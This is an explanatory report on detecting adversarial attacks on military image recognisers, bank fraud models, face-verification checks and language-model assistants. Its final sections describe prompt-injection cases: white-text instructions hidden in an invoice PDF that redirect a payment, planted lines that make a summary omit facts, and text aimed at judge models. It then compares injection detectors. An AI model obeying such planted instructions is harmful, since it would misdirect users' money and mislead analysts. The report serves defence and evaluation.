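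1. Use the model's gradients to find the region that contributed most to the label.
2. Cut that region out and paste it onto a set of clean test images.
3. Count how many of those images now get the same label.
4. Paste a meaningless pattern of the same shape onto the same images, and check how confident the model remains.

The last step is a control, because covering the middle of any picture may change its label. The region is suspect only if it changes labels that the meaningless pattern does not. Suppose the recogniser labels a launcher "lorry". If the region changes the labels of 94 out of 100 test images to "lorry" and the meaningless pattern changes hardly any, the region is probably a patch. The cab of a real lorry might change only 12 of the 100 labels.

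This works when the patch creates a false label, but an attacker usually wants the vehicle to disappear, which leaves no label to trace back to a region. The defender can instead cover each part of the image in turn and see whether a vehicle appears. The statistic is the number of covered versions that give a different answer from the rest. PatchCleanser, published by Xiang and colleagues in 2022, uses two rounds of such masks on image classifiers and can guarantee the right answer under certain conditions. On ImageNet, the guarantee held for 62% of images against any single square patch covering up to 2% of the image.

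None of the statistical detectors can offer a guarantee like this, which holds even if the attacker knows the method. But it doesn't cover a larger patch or several patches at once, and a vehicle may fill so little of an aerial image that a patch covering 2% of the picture would hide it completely. Masking also takes time, since checking 36 positions requires 36 runs of the model.

A faster search measures how irregular the brightness values are in each small window, since many calculated patches look like coloured noise. But gravel and leaves can look irregular too, and an attacker can require the patch to be smooth. Braunegg and colleagues found that detectors could flag the printed patches in their photographs fairly well, including some that treated a patch as an unusual part of a natural image, but those patches were not designed to avoid detection.

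### From public photographs to military sensors

USAD, GeoDetect and the response-profile detector were tested mainly on public photographs in which one object fills much of the frame. The attacks in these tests made tiny changes to pixels all over the image. In an aerial image, a vehicle may be 20 pixels long, and the recogniser has to find it as well as name it. The attacker can change only the vehicle and its surroundings, but by any amount.

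The published rates therefore don't carry over, but the procedures can if the armed force collects its own clean images and sets its own thresholds. It would need separate sets of images for different seasons, terrain, heights and cameras, because snow or a new lens can change an image's features as much as an attack does. At the CSIS event, the US Army's Alex Miller said that optics perform badly when light bounces off moisture and sand, and that laboratory tests tend to leave out such conditions. Public radar data has the same weakness. In the usual MSTAR test, the training images were taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and the test images at 15 degrees, so the two sets are very similar.

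The pixel attacks in these studies would be realistic if an enemy had broken into the link between camera and model. To detect this, the camera could sign each frame cryptographically, and the computer running the model could reject any frame altered in transit. This is far more reliable than looking for statistical traces, but it is useless against a painted vehicle, because the camera would sign a true picture of it.

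### Cross-checking between sensors and over time

A second sensor provides evidence that a single image lacks. A printed patch that hides a lorry from a colour camera won't normally hide the heat of its engine from a thermal camera. The detector runs a recogniser on each sensor's output, matches the results by position on the ground, and raises an alarm if one recogniser finds a vehicle where the other finds none. If a patch defeats the colour camera 80% of the time and the thermal camera 10% of the time, and the failures are unrelated, it defeats both only 8% of the time.

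The sensors' failures are often related, because the enemy can design for both. According to The War Zone, the black paint on Russia's warships was formulated to suppress infrared. In *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues (2021) designed solid objects for the road that a self-driving car's camera and laser scanner both missed, with a success rate above 90% in their tests. Sensors also commonly disagree when there is no attack. A lorry parked overnight may not stand out in infrared because it is no warmer than the ground, and around dawn and dusk objects and their background often pass through the same temperature.

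Software can also check whether a vehicle disappears implausibly between frames. Once the recogniser has found a lorry, tracking software predicts where it should be in the next frame. A useful statistic is the share of frames in which the tracking software predicts a vehicle but the recogniser finds nothing. If the recogniser finds a lorry in an open field for 40 frames, misses it for 25 as the drone circles, and then finds it again in the same place, the lorry may carry a patch that hides it only from certain angles. Trees and smoke produce the same pattern, so the software needs a map or a depth measurement to rule them out. If the patch works from the first frame, the software never starts tracking the lorry, and the defender has to compare the area with images from an earlier flight.

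### Working without a network link

Jamming may cut a drone off from its base, so a detector that sends data to a cloud service can fail just when the enemy is most active. The detector, its thresholds and its clean reference data all have to be on board. An analyst cannot help while the link is down, so the owner has to decide before the flight how the drone should respond to an alarm. It could keep watching from another angle or wait for a human decision before selecting a target, and in either case store the suspect images until it lands.

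Computing power limits the choice of method. On an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's full detector took about 29 milliseconds per image because it runs the model on four versions of each image. That is 34 images a second, barely enough for ordinary video. A small drone carries a much weaker processor. GeoDetect's k-NN score took about 6 milliseconds on the same hardware. An armed force might run a fast check on every frame and use slower ones only on images that would lead it to attack.

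### What GARD left behind and what SABER tests

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, announced a programme on these attacks called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which aimed to find defences that work against many kinds of attack instead of one. Its most visible products are tools for testing: Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions; further development of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks and defences; and the APRICOT photographs. A buyer can use these tools to rerun a supplier's test with different attacks, but they don't amount to a general defence.

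This research also did not establish how much damage the attacks would do in battle. DARPA says that researchers have usually tested patches, poisoning and model theft in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. The tyres don't contradict this, because they are ordinary objects and their effect has not been measured.

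GARD's successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to supply that evidence. It is assembling a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA's call for bids, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, covers ground vehicles and rotary-wing aircraft with some autonomy. The team may combine printed or manufactured objects with attacks on the model, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told DARPA that researchers haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine such methods.

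The test systems make SABER harder for the attacker than most published experiments. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. When a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the red team will need to consider effects on multiple sensors. DARPA will also give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much an enemy gains from, for example, capturing a drone instead of guessing at its model. SABER tests attacks, so it won't rank detectors, but a buyer could ask a supplier whose detector has been tested only on altered photographs to run it on SABER's recordings.

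## Detecting manipulated transactions and forged identity checks in finance

A thief attacking a bank's fraud model has to do it through an ordinary payment, whereas an enemy hiding a launcher can cover it with any pattern. The thief usually learns only whether the payment went through, and may lose the card by trying. Banks also verify new customers' identities by asking them to show their faces to a phone camera. A forger has much more freedom in these checks because he uses his own phone.

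### One payment and the fields a thief controls

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy a $400 phone from an online shop. The fraud model might receive this invented record:

| Field | Value | Can the thief change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $400 | Yes, by buying something cheaper |
| Time | 02:10 | Yes, by waiting |
| Type of shop | Electronics | Yes, if another type of shop sells goods he can resell |
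| Device | New to this account | Partly: he can imitate a common phone, but not easily the cardholder's own |
| Delivery address | 900 km from the cardholder's home | Partly: he needs somewhere to collect the parcel |
| Card's total today | $460 | Only through the amount, since the cardholder had already spent $60 |
| Amount divided by the average payment | 10 | Only through the amount |
| Cardholder's average payment | $40 | No |
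| Disputes in the past year | 0 | No |

If the thief cuts the amount to $200, the day's total drops to $260 and the ratio to 5. An attack designed for images would change the three fields independently. It might lower the ratio to 2 while leaving the amount at $400, or label the shop as 90% electronics and 10% groceries. No real payment could produce either record.

A thief who makes a cheaper purchase to evade a fraud model may also halve what he steals. Most of the changes he can make take money or effort, whereas an attacker loses nothing by changing a pixel in an image by a few grey levels. The smallest change that fools a fraud model may therefore not be the one that takes the least money or effort. Loan applicants can often experiment more easily than thieves, because many lenders give free quotes online.

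### Success rates and impossible records

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a simple fraud-detection model (logistic regression) trained on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They had white-box access and used the fast gradient sign method, which cut the share of frauds the model caught from 92% to 56%.

No thief could have carried out this attack as described. To protect customers, the publishers of the data had replaced every field except time and amount with 28 anonymous mixtures of the original fields. The attack moved each mixture by about 2.2. In one fraudulent transaction it altered, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time changed by about two seconds. A thief can't set a mixture directly, and there may be no real purchase that would produce all 28 values the attack needs.

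The changes were also large. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on the same payments but limited each change to a tenth of a standard deviation, and the attack did not flip any decisions. That isn't much reassurance either, since their test set contained only about ten frauds.

FraudBench is mainly meant to measure how much an attack's success depends on the rules of the test. Zeng and colleagues ran several versions of a white-box attack, a ten-step variant of projected gradient descent. One version can change any field, and the testers then discard records that break a business rule. Another repairs the record after every step so that it obeys the business rules. A third does the same but also freezes the fields that a customer or thief couldn't change.

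For loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform, the main repair concerns the monthly instalment, which follows from the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $n$:

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^n}{(1+r)^n-1}$$

A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of about $332. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,000, the program overwrites the instalment with $299 before the next step.

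The table gives the number of valid records whose classification changed, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Free attack, invalid records discarded | Record repaired at each step | Repaired, with frozen fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A lender who attacked its own model without constraints and then discarded the invalid records would find about four successes and might think the model safe. An attacker who follows the rules succeeds on 2,832 loans, about 11% of the roughly 26,800 in the test set. Freezing fields did not hinder this attacker, since the repaired attack had also flipped about 2,830 loans before the validity check. The changes that mattered were evidently to fields that borrowers fill in themselves.

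The online payments gave the opposite result. Freezing the fields a thief can't reach cut the successes from 93.7 to 4.3, so nearly all of them had relied on changing those fields. A bank can therefore design its model to give less weight to what the customer types and more to its own records.

These counts need careful interpretation because they treat every changed classification as a success, even when a good borrower is reclassified as bad, which no fraudster wants. The Lending Club model was also weak before the attack. Its PR-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks rare cases above common ones, was 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for guessing. The budget of 0.1 is too small to switch a category, because a shop type stored as 1 can fall only to 0.9 and the repair rounds it back up. The test therefore doesn't cover a thief who switches to a different type of shop.

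Many banks use boosted decision trees, which have no gradient for this attack to follow. Zeng and colleagues attacked them with black-box methods, but only in the free version and the one that discards invalid records, so FraudBench doesn't show how trees would fare against an attacker who keeps every record valid. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports a black-box attack that needs only the model's decisions. On a public set of credit-card applications, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against every classifier tested, including boosted trees. That figure is best read as an upper limit for a real applicant, who has to be able to make the changes and make enough attempts.

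*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) reports the closest published test to a real attack. The researchers used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud system in daily use. The system gave 35 of them (80%) a lower risk score than the original. A lower score may still be high enough for the bank to decline the payment, so 80% is not an attack success rate. Random changes might also lower the score of an obvious fraud, because most payments are legitimate, so a fair test would compare the researchers' changes with random ones.

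Zeng and colleagues also tried a simple defence that resets any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. It did not help on the loans and made results worse on both sets of payments. An attack that moves each value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely crosses that limit. Adversarial training did better, raising the PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans and from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments.

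### HiddenLayer's test for a payments company

HiddenLayer (2024) describes a red-team exercise for an unnamed financial company with over 50 million users and more than 5 billion transactions a year. HiddenLayer's staff looked for fields that an attacker can influence and that push the model's decision towards "legitimate". They also tried to make the model accept transactions it had classified as fraud by changing as few fields as possible, and looked for ways to improve the model.

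Counting changed fields suits payments better than measuring the size of the change, as image tests do, but it is still a rough guide to the effort a thief needs. Waiting until noon and taking over the cardholder's phone each change one field, although the second is much harder.

HiddenLayer recommended monitoring the models' inputs and outputs during use to flag and block suspected attacks, and presented its own runtime monitor as the way to do it. The case study lists extraction, tampering, poisoning and inference among the techniques the monitor protects against. The list doesn't include evasion, the subject of the exercise, but HiddenLayer doesn't claim it is complete.

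The customer received a ranked list of weaknesses. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many altered transactions passed, how many attempts they took or whether its staff could see the model's scores. It also gives no detection rate or false alarm rate for the monitor. At about 14 million transactions a day, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 14,000 alarms a day. The case study is evidence that a large payments company thought the test was worth buying, but not that the monitor works. HiddenLayer could supply some of the missing evidence by switching on the monitor and replaying the altered transactions that passed.

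### Telling an attack on the model from ordinary fraud

A fraud model flags payments that resemble past frauds. A detector of attacks on the model has to find payments that someone designed to avoid that resemblance. A bank can deal with an ordinary fraud by blocking the card, but an attack that works on one card will work on others until the bank changes the model.

Banks already have most of the tools they need to detect these attacks. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Transforming fraud detection with generative AI* describes combining fixed rules, predictive models and graph analytics, which maps relationships between people and accounts. It also warns that criminals can simulate normal transaction behaviour to get past risk scoring.

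The simplest check is a consistency rule, which recalculates any field that follows from others and flags a mismatch. In FraudBench's results on the Lending Club loans, such rules would have caught about 99.9% of the free attack's successes, but none of the 2,832 successes by the attacker who obeyed them. The rules are still worth having because they force an attacker to do the extra work of obeying them. But a mismatch doesn't prove that someone is attacking the AI system. A traveller whose phone still shows the time at home may break a rule, and so may a customer who has moved house. A thief who guesses the billing postcode wrongly also causes a mismatch, but that is ordinary fraud. If a software update starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars, every payment will look like an attack.

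Links between accounts can expose a thief who uses many cards to search for payments that a fraud model will approve. The bank groups accounts that share a device, delivery address or payee, and checks whether payments within each group vary systematically, such as $400, $350 and $300 at the same shop on three cards. Monitoring query sequences depends on this grouping. A link alone is weak evidence, because families and students in one building also share networks and addresses. Ordinary fraud gangs also reuse phones, and their members may try smaller amounts after a decline without intending to probe a model.

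A change in the distribution of scores can reveal an attack too subtle to show in any one payment. Banks often measure this drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of payments in each score band now, $q_i$, with the usual share, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose 90% of payments usually score low, 8% medium and 2% high, and this week the shares are 88%, 11% and 1%. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.017. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 counts as stable, yet the share of high-scoring payments has halved, perhaps because thieves have learned to keep their scores down. A bank looking for attacks should therefore watch the top band separately. It should also watch the scores just below the threshold for declining a payment, because an attacker who stops as soon as a payment gets through will tend to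 score there.

Drift has many innocent causes. Christmas shopping, higher prices and new types of customer all move the scores, and the arrest of a fraud gang would empty the top score band just as a successful attack would. But a few dozen disguised frauds among millions of payments won't noticeably move them.

Customers' disputes provide the best evidence, but they arrive weeks after the payments. Once the bank knows which approved payments were frauds, an analyst can score them again with a second model that uses only the fields a thief can't change. If the second model rates a payment as risky and the main model rated it as safe, the fields under the thief's control probably caused the main model's error. A group of these payments with the same disguise, such as amounts just under $200 at grocery shops, suggests that somebody has found a way to get fraud past the main model.

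Even then, the thieves may have copied a trick without knowing why it worked. Honest customers whose habits have changed can cause the same disagreement between the models, and some of them dispute purchases they made and forgot. Declined payments seldom get a reliable label, because nobody can dispute a payment that never happened, so the bank may never recognise failed attacks. It also learns of successful attacks late.

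### The tax-invoice fraud

The best-known attack on a face check targeted a Chinese government tax platform, but banks use the same kind of check to open accounts. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, Shanghai prosecutors charged two people who had been operating since 2018. The group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market, then used an app to turn each photograph into a video in which the person appeared to nod, shake their head, blink and open their mouth.

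A suspect explained that, in the last step, the group used a specially prepared phone that took control of its own camera. When the platform tried to capture a face, the camera never started, and the platform received the finished video instead. The check passed as if the person in the photograph were in front of the phone. The group's shell company could then issue false tax invoices.

MITRE ATLAS records the case as AML.CS0004. According to Prompt Risk DB's copy, *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, the attackers fed in the video with a virtual camera app, passed the check as the victim, and used their access to the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients.

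The prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), but other sources describe similar sums as income or losses. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* says the pair allegedly "netted" 500 million yuan, AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) says they collected $77 million, and a MITRE fact sheet (2023) reports losses of over $77 million. The value printed on a false invoice is neither the forger's income nor the tax the state loses. Both are probably much smaller, so $77 million is a poor estimate of what a failed face check costs a bank.

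Yuan (2021) reports in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News that the people who made the videos also helped other customers defeat identity checks in apps for payments, shopping, security and government services, and that courts held them liable for infringing personal information. Biometric Update gives the price of such a service as 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38.

Later cases needed less preparation. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who used face-swapping software to get into 23 people's accounts on a financial platform. He had bought the personal data of 1.95 million people but stole only 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account, and went to prison for four and a half years. In December 2025 MITRE published a case study of a similar attack on identity checks for new customers. SecurityBrief's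 *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that the attackers were the red team of iProov, which sells face verification, working in a test environment.

### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, the forger shows the camera a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. The camera works normally and records a real object, so the detector looks for signs that the object isn't a living face. Paper is flat, a screen may leave a pattern of fine lines in the picture, and a mask lacks the small movements of skin. Some systems add a depth or infrared sensor.

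In an injection attack, such as the tax-invoice fraud, the forger replaces the camera's video with another before the software analyses it. There is no paper or screen in front of the camera for the software to detect, and the video may be a genuine recording of the victim. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, divides defences into those that detect the method of injection and those that detect the injected video.

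To detect the method, an app can check for a virtual camera, an emulator (a program that imitates a phone on a computer) or a phone whose owner has removed its security restrictions. But honest customers sometimes have such phones, and some office workers use virtual cameras to change their background. A stronger defence is for the camera to sign its video cryptographically. An armed force can require this of its own drones, but a bank has to accept whatever phone the customer owns. Experts cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* think the camera's own software could sign the video, but that this is unlikely to become compulsory soon.

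To detect a forged video, the bank can ask for actions in an order that the forger couldn't have predicted. The tax fraudsters' video contained four actions, which have 24 possible orders. If the platform had asked for them in a random order, a single video made in advance would have matched about 4% of the time. The draft suggests more than a hundred possible orders, and five different actions would provide 120. The bank's server should choose the order, since the forger can alter anything generated on his own phone.

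A challenge such as asking the user to turn their head doesn't stop a live face-swap, because the forger can turn his own head. The detector has to look for flaws in the picture, such as blur around the mouth and eyes. The app can make flaws more likely by asking the user to pass a hand in front of the face. It can also compare the video with the phone's motion sensor readings. If the picture shakes while the phone lies still on a table, the video probably didn't come from the phone's camera.

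A monitor that receives only the face model's inputs and outputs, like HiddenLayer's, runs too late in the process to check the camera. If the injected video is convincing, the monitor receives the features of the right face and a correct match.

### The error rates that test standards require

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 30107-3, sets out how to test detectors of presentation attacks. Its two main measures are close relatives of the detection rate and the false alarm rate:

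- **APCER** is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. Testers calculate it separately for each "species" of fake, such as masks made in one way from one material.
- **BPCER** is the share of genuine attempts that the detector flags as attacks.

The standard uses an example to show why the results for each species must be kept separate. Testers try ten species on two systems. The first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, an average detection rate of 90%. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. The first is less secure despite its higher average, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets in every time. Its worst APCER is 100%, compared with 15% for the second. A buyer should ask for the worst APCER and the list of species tested.

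IAPAR applies to a complete system that also compares the face with a stored one, and is the share of impostor attacks of one species that the system accepts. A system that rejected everybody would have a perfect IAPAR of zero, so the 2023 edition added RIAPAR, the sum of IAPAR and the share of genuine users the system rejects. If a system accepts 4% of impostor attacks and rejects 6% of genuine users, its RIAPAR is 10%.

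None of these rates can be safely applied to a new kind of fake. According to the standard, another laboratory may not be able to reproduce them, because so much depends on the tester's skill. The standard also covers only attacks at the camera, so the tax platform could have passed this test with an APCER of zero for every species and still accepted the injected videos.

A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection attacks. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* dates it to November 2024. In July 2026, Biometric Update called it the only formal specification in operation for them. ISO/IEC 25456, a draft international standard, builds on it.

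The 2025 draft doesn't require an error rate for attacks. Testers report only how often the system rejects genuine users, as BPCER for a detector or as the false non-match rate for a complete system, and the draft gives more than 15% as an example of a rate too high to pass. Attack tests are pass or fail. If an attack gets through once and the testers can repeat it, the system has a weakness, and they rate how difficult the attack was. This makes sense for software, because a forger who finds a working injection can reuse it, but it also means the certificate gives a bank no detection rate to use when estimating its losses.

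Testers score an attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and access it needs, once for discovering it and once for repeating it. The tax-invoice fraud can be scored this way with some guesses. If the group took under a week to develop the method (3 points), had moderate skill (2) and needed a specialised phone (2), discovery scores 7. If repeating the attack took under an hour (0) with the same skill (2) and phone, which counts for 4 at this stage, repetition scores 6. Photographs of faces are easy to get and nobody was supervising, so those add nothing. The total is 13, which the draft classes as "basic", the lowest of its four rated levels.

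A system that passes at level 2 should stop attacks rated up to 39 points. The draft requires at least ten types of fake video, two injection methods and 25 working days for that level. Level 3 requires 15 types, three methods and at least 30 days. Developers can declare their own conformity at level 1, so a bank that sees a claim of conformity should ask which level it refers to.

Independent testing at the higher levels is only beginning. Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) announces tests up to level 3 by the laboratory iBeta. At level 3, iBeta's staff alter the core of a phone's operating system to replace the video. iBeta expects the international standard in 2027. A European technical specification for identity checks, ETSI TS 119 461, already requires providers to test for injection and document the results,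 so a bank can ask its supplier for those documents.

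## Detecting prompt injection in language-model assistants

Suppose a business customer asks a bank to pay an $8,400 supplier invoice and attaches it as a PDF. A clerk tells the bank's language-model assistant to read the invoice and prepare the payment. Somebody has added an instruction to the invoice, in white text on the white page, for any AI system reading it to use a different account number.

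The assistant's software extracts the text from the PDF and puts it next to the clerk's request in the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. The model then calls a tool (a program it may use) to look up the supplier, reads the tool's output and drafts the payment. A detector can examine the extracted text, the tool's output, the model's internal calculations or the drafted payment.

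The clerk sees a normal invoice. The detector may also miss that the line was white, because text detectors usually receive only the extracted text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in PDFs, notes this limitation. The bank can check for hidden text by converting each page to an image, running text recognition on it and comparing the result with the extracted text.

An assistant that summarises foreign documents for an intelligence analyst has the same weakness, but an attack on it leaves less evidence. The writer of a document could add a line telling the assistant to leave a unit's location out of the summary. The attack doesn't trigger a payment or an email, and the analyst can't notice the omission without reading the original.

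### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors search for known phrases. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested his own tool's search patterns on three public collections of attacks. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35–45% of the subtler ones planted in other text.

A **small classifier** is a neural network trained on texts labelled as attacks or harmless. It splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), reads a fixed number of them at a time, often 512, and gives the probability that they contain an attack. The usual alarm threshold is 0.5. HiddenLayer's patent *Generative artificial intelligence model prompt injection classifier* describes a detector of this type. The detector converts the prompt into a list of numbers and classifies it. A program between the user and the model then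 lets the prompt through, flags it, changes it or blocks it.

A **second language model** can act as a judge. It receives the clerk's request and the invoice text, and has to say whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the clerk did not ask for. The software takes the score from the probabilities that the judge gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first word:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

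A judge can take the clerk's request into account, which most small classifiers can't do. But it is slower, and because it follows instructions, an attacker can include instructions aimed at it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that text aimed at the judge raised the share of attacks it missed from 71% to 81%. The same text made two small classifiers catch many more attacks, probably because the text itself looked like an attack. This is a reason to run a judge and a small classifier together.

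A **check on the action** compares the assistant's next step with the user's task. If the clerk asked to pay a supplier and the drafted payment goes to an account that isn't in the supplier's record, the check stops it, however the attacker worded the instruction. But suppliers change banks, so the check will sometimes stop a legitimate payment. It also can't help the analyst, because writing a summary is what the analyst asked the assistant to do.

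**Activation tests** examine the numbers that the model's layers compute as it processes its input. One detector, Attention Tracker, checks for a shift in the model's attention from its trusted instructions to the injected text. Others feed numbers from a middle layer to a small classifier. A bank that rents its model can't normally see these numbers, but the patent *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis* also covers taking them from a stand-in model.

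The research project GAVEL uses rules that match combinations of a model's activation patterns, such as "create content" with "personal information". According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), the method does not depend on the text's language, which would suit analysts who read foreign-language documents. However, GAVEL is designed to detect misuse in general, and prompt injection may not produce the patterns in its rules.

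### Testing detectors on what an agent reads

Developers usually advertise a detector by its score on a public benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested whether these scores predict how well a detector works inside an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks with tools.

Liu used two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers office work, travel, chat and banking, and τ-bench covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu first ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, to guarantee harmless outputs. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled each output that changed as an attack. For comparison, Liu also tested the detectors on BIPIA, an older benchmark with attacks in emails, tables and programming answers.

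The study covered fifteen detectors and two judges. The table shows false alarm rates at the usual threshold of 0.5, and detection rates at thresholds that gave a 1% false alarm rate on each benchmark.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
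| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a 2025 comparison, used BIPIA and found PIGuard effective. A buyer who relied on that comparison would have chosen a poor detector for an agent.

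The share of blocked tasks is higher than the false alarm rate because one false alarm can stop a whole task. If a task needs $n$ tool outputs and each has a chance $f$ of causing a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of blocking the task is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

AgentDojo tasks need about 3.5 outputs each, so a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 3.5% of tasks. PIGuard's rate of 29.5% would block about 71% if its false alarms were independent, but the actual figure was 60% because they tended to fall in the same tasks. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave the tool's routine confirmation of the new password the highest possible score, 1.00, so an agent that dropped flagged outputs would have failed a harmless task.

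### Training data that overlaps with the benchmark

PIGuard's developers published its training data, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half, so the developers had not broken BIPIA's rules. But the two halves are so alike that PIGuard did almost as well on the unseen attacks (95.1%) as on the full set (97.9%).

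Training a detector on the attacks seems to help very little. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources that Liu checked. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, so the benchmark inputs resembled its training data even though the attacks were new.

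Liu searched only for exact copies, so there may be more overlap. Still, a bank should ask what kind of text a supplier trained its detector on, as well as whether the training data included any of the test data.

### False alarms that depend on format

The format of a tool's output can trigger a false alarm even when the output contains no instructions. AgentDojo's tools return records with a field name before each value, such as "amount" before 8,400. When Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. Another detector, Sheltron, lets the user label a text's source. Labelling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false alarm rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

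Tests on ordinary text don't show how often a detector will flag harmless tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in τ-bench. A bank can easily measure the rate on its own systems by running a few thousand past tool outputs through the detector.

However, a better format does not make an unsuitable detector effective. Without the field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

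Nearly all the detectors also missed most of the BIPIA attacks that made the assistant do an unrelated, harmless task. Only PIGuard caught more than 39% of them. One judge caught only 1% of the attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's question. These attacks are the most similar to the one on the analyst. Liu had asked the judge about unwanted actions, so a question about altered answers might have worked better.

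These detection rates are all upper limits because Liu used fixed attacks and chose each threshold on the same harmless data used to measure false alarms.

### Eleven detectors on legal contracts

Contracts are more like the documents a bank's customers send than tool outputs are. They are long and full of legitimate instructions, and someone outside the bank may have written them. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work for the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested eleven detectors on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones.

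They first ran the detectors on the unaltered contracts. They then inserted nine attacks, one at a time, into 60 contracts from each set. Each attack told an automated reviewer to give a false answer, skip a question or use only certain text as evidence. The table shows the results for some detectors and for a list of five search patterns. The false alarm rates are for the usual settings, while the detectors' detection rates are for settings that give a 1% false alarm rate.

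| Detector | False alarms, private contracts | False alarms, public contracts | Attacks caught, private | Attacks caught, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0% | 0.2% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
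| Five search patterns | 0.3% | 0.0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Contract length explains part of the false alarms. Most of the detectors process a contract in pieces of about 512 tokens and flag it if any piece scores above the threshold. The median contract has 13 pieces, so with a false alarm rate of 1% per piece, about 12% of contracts of that length would be wrongly flagged.

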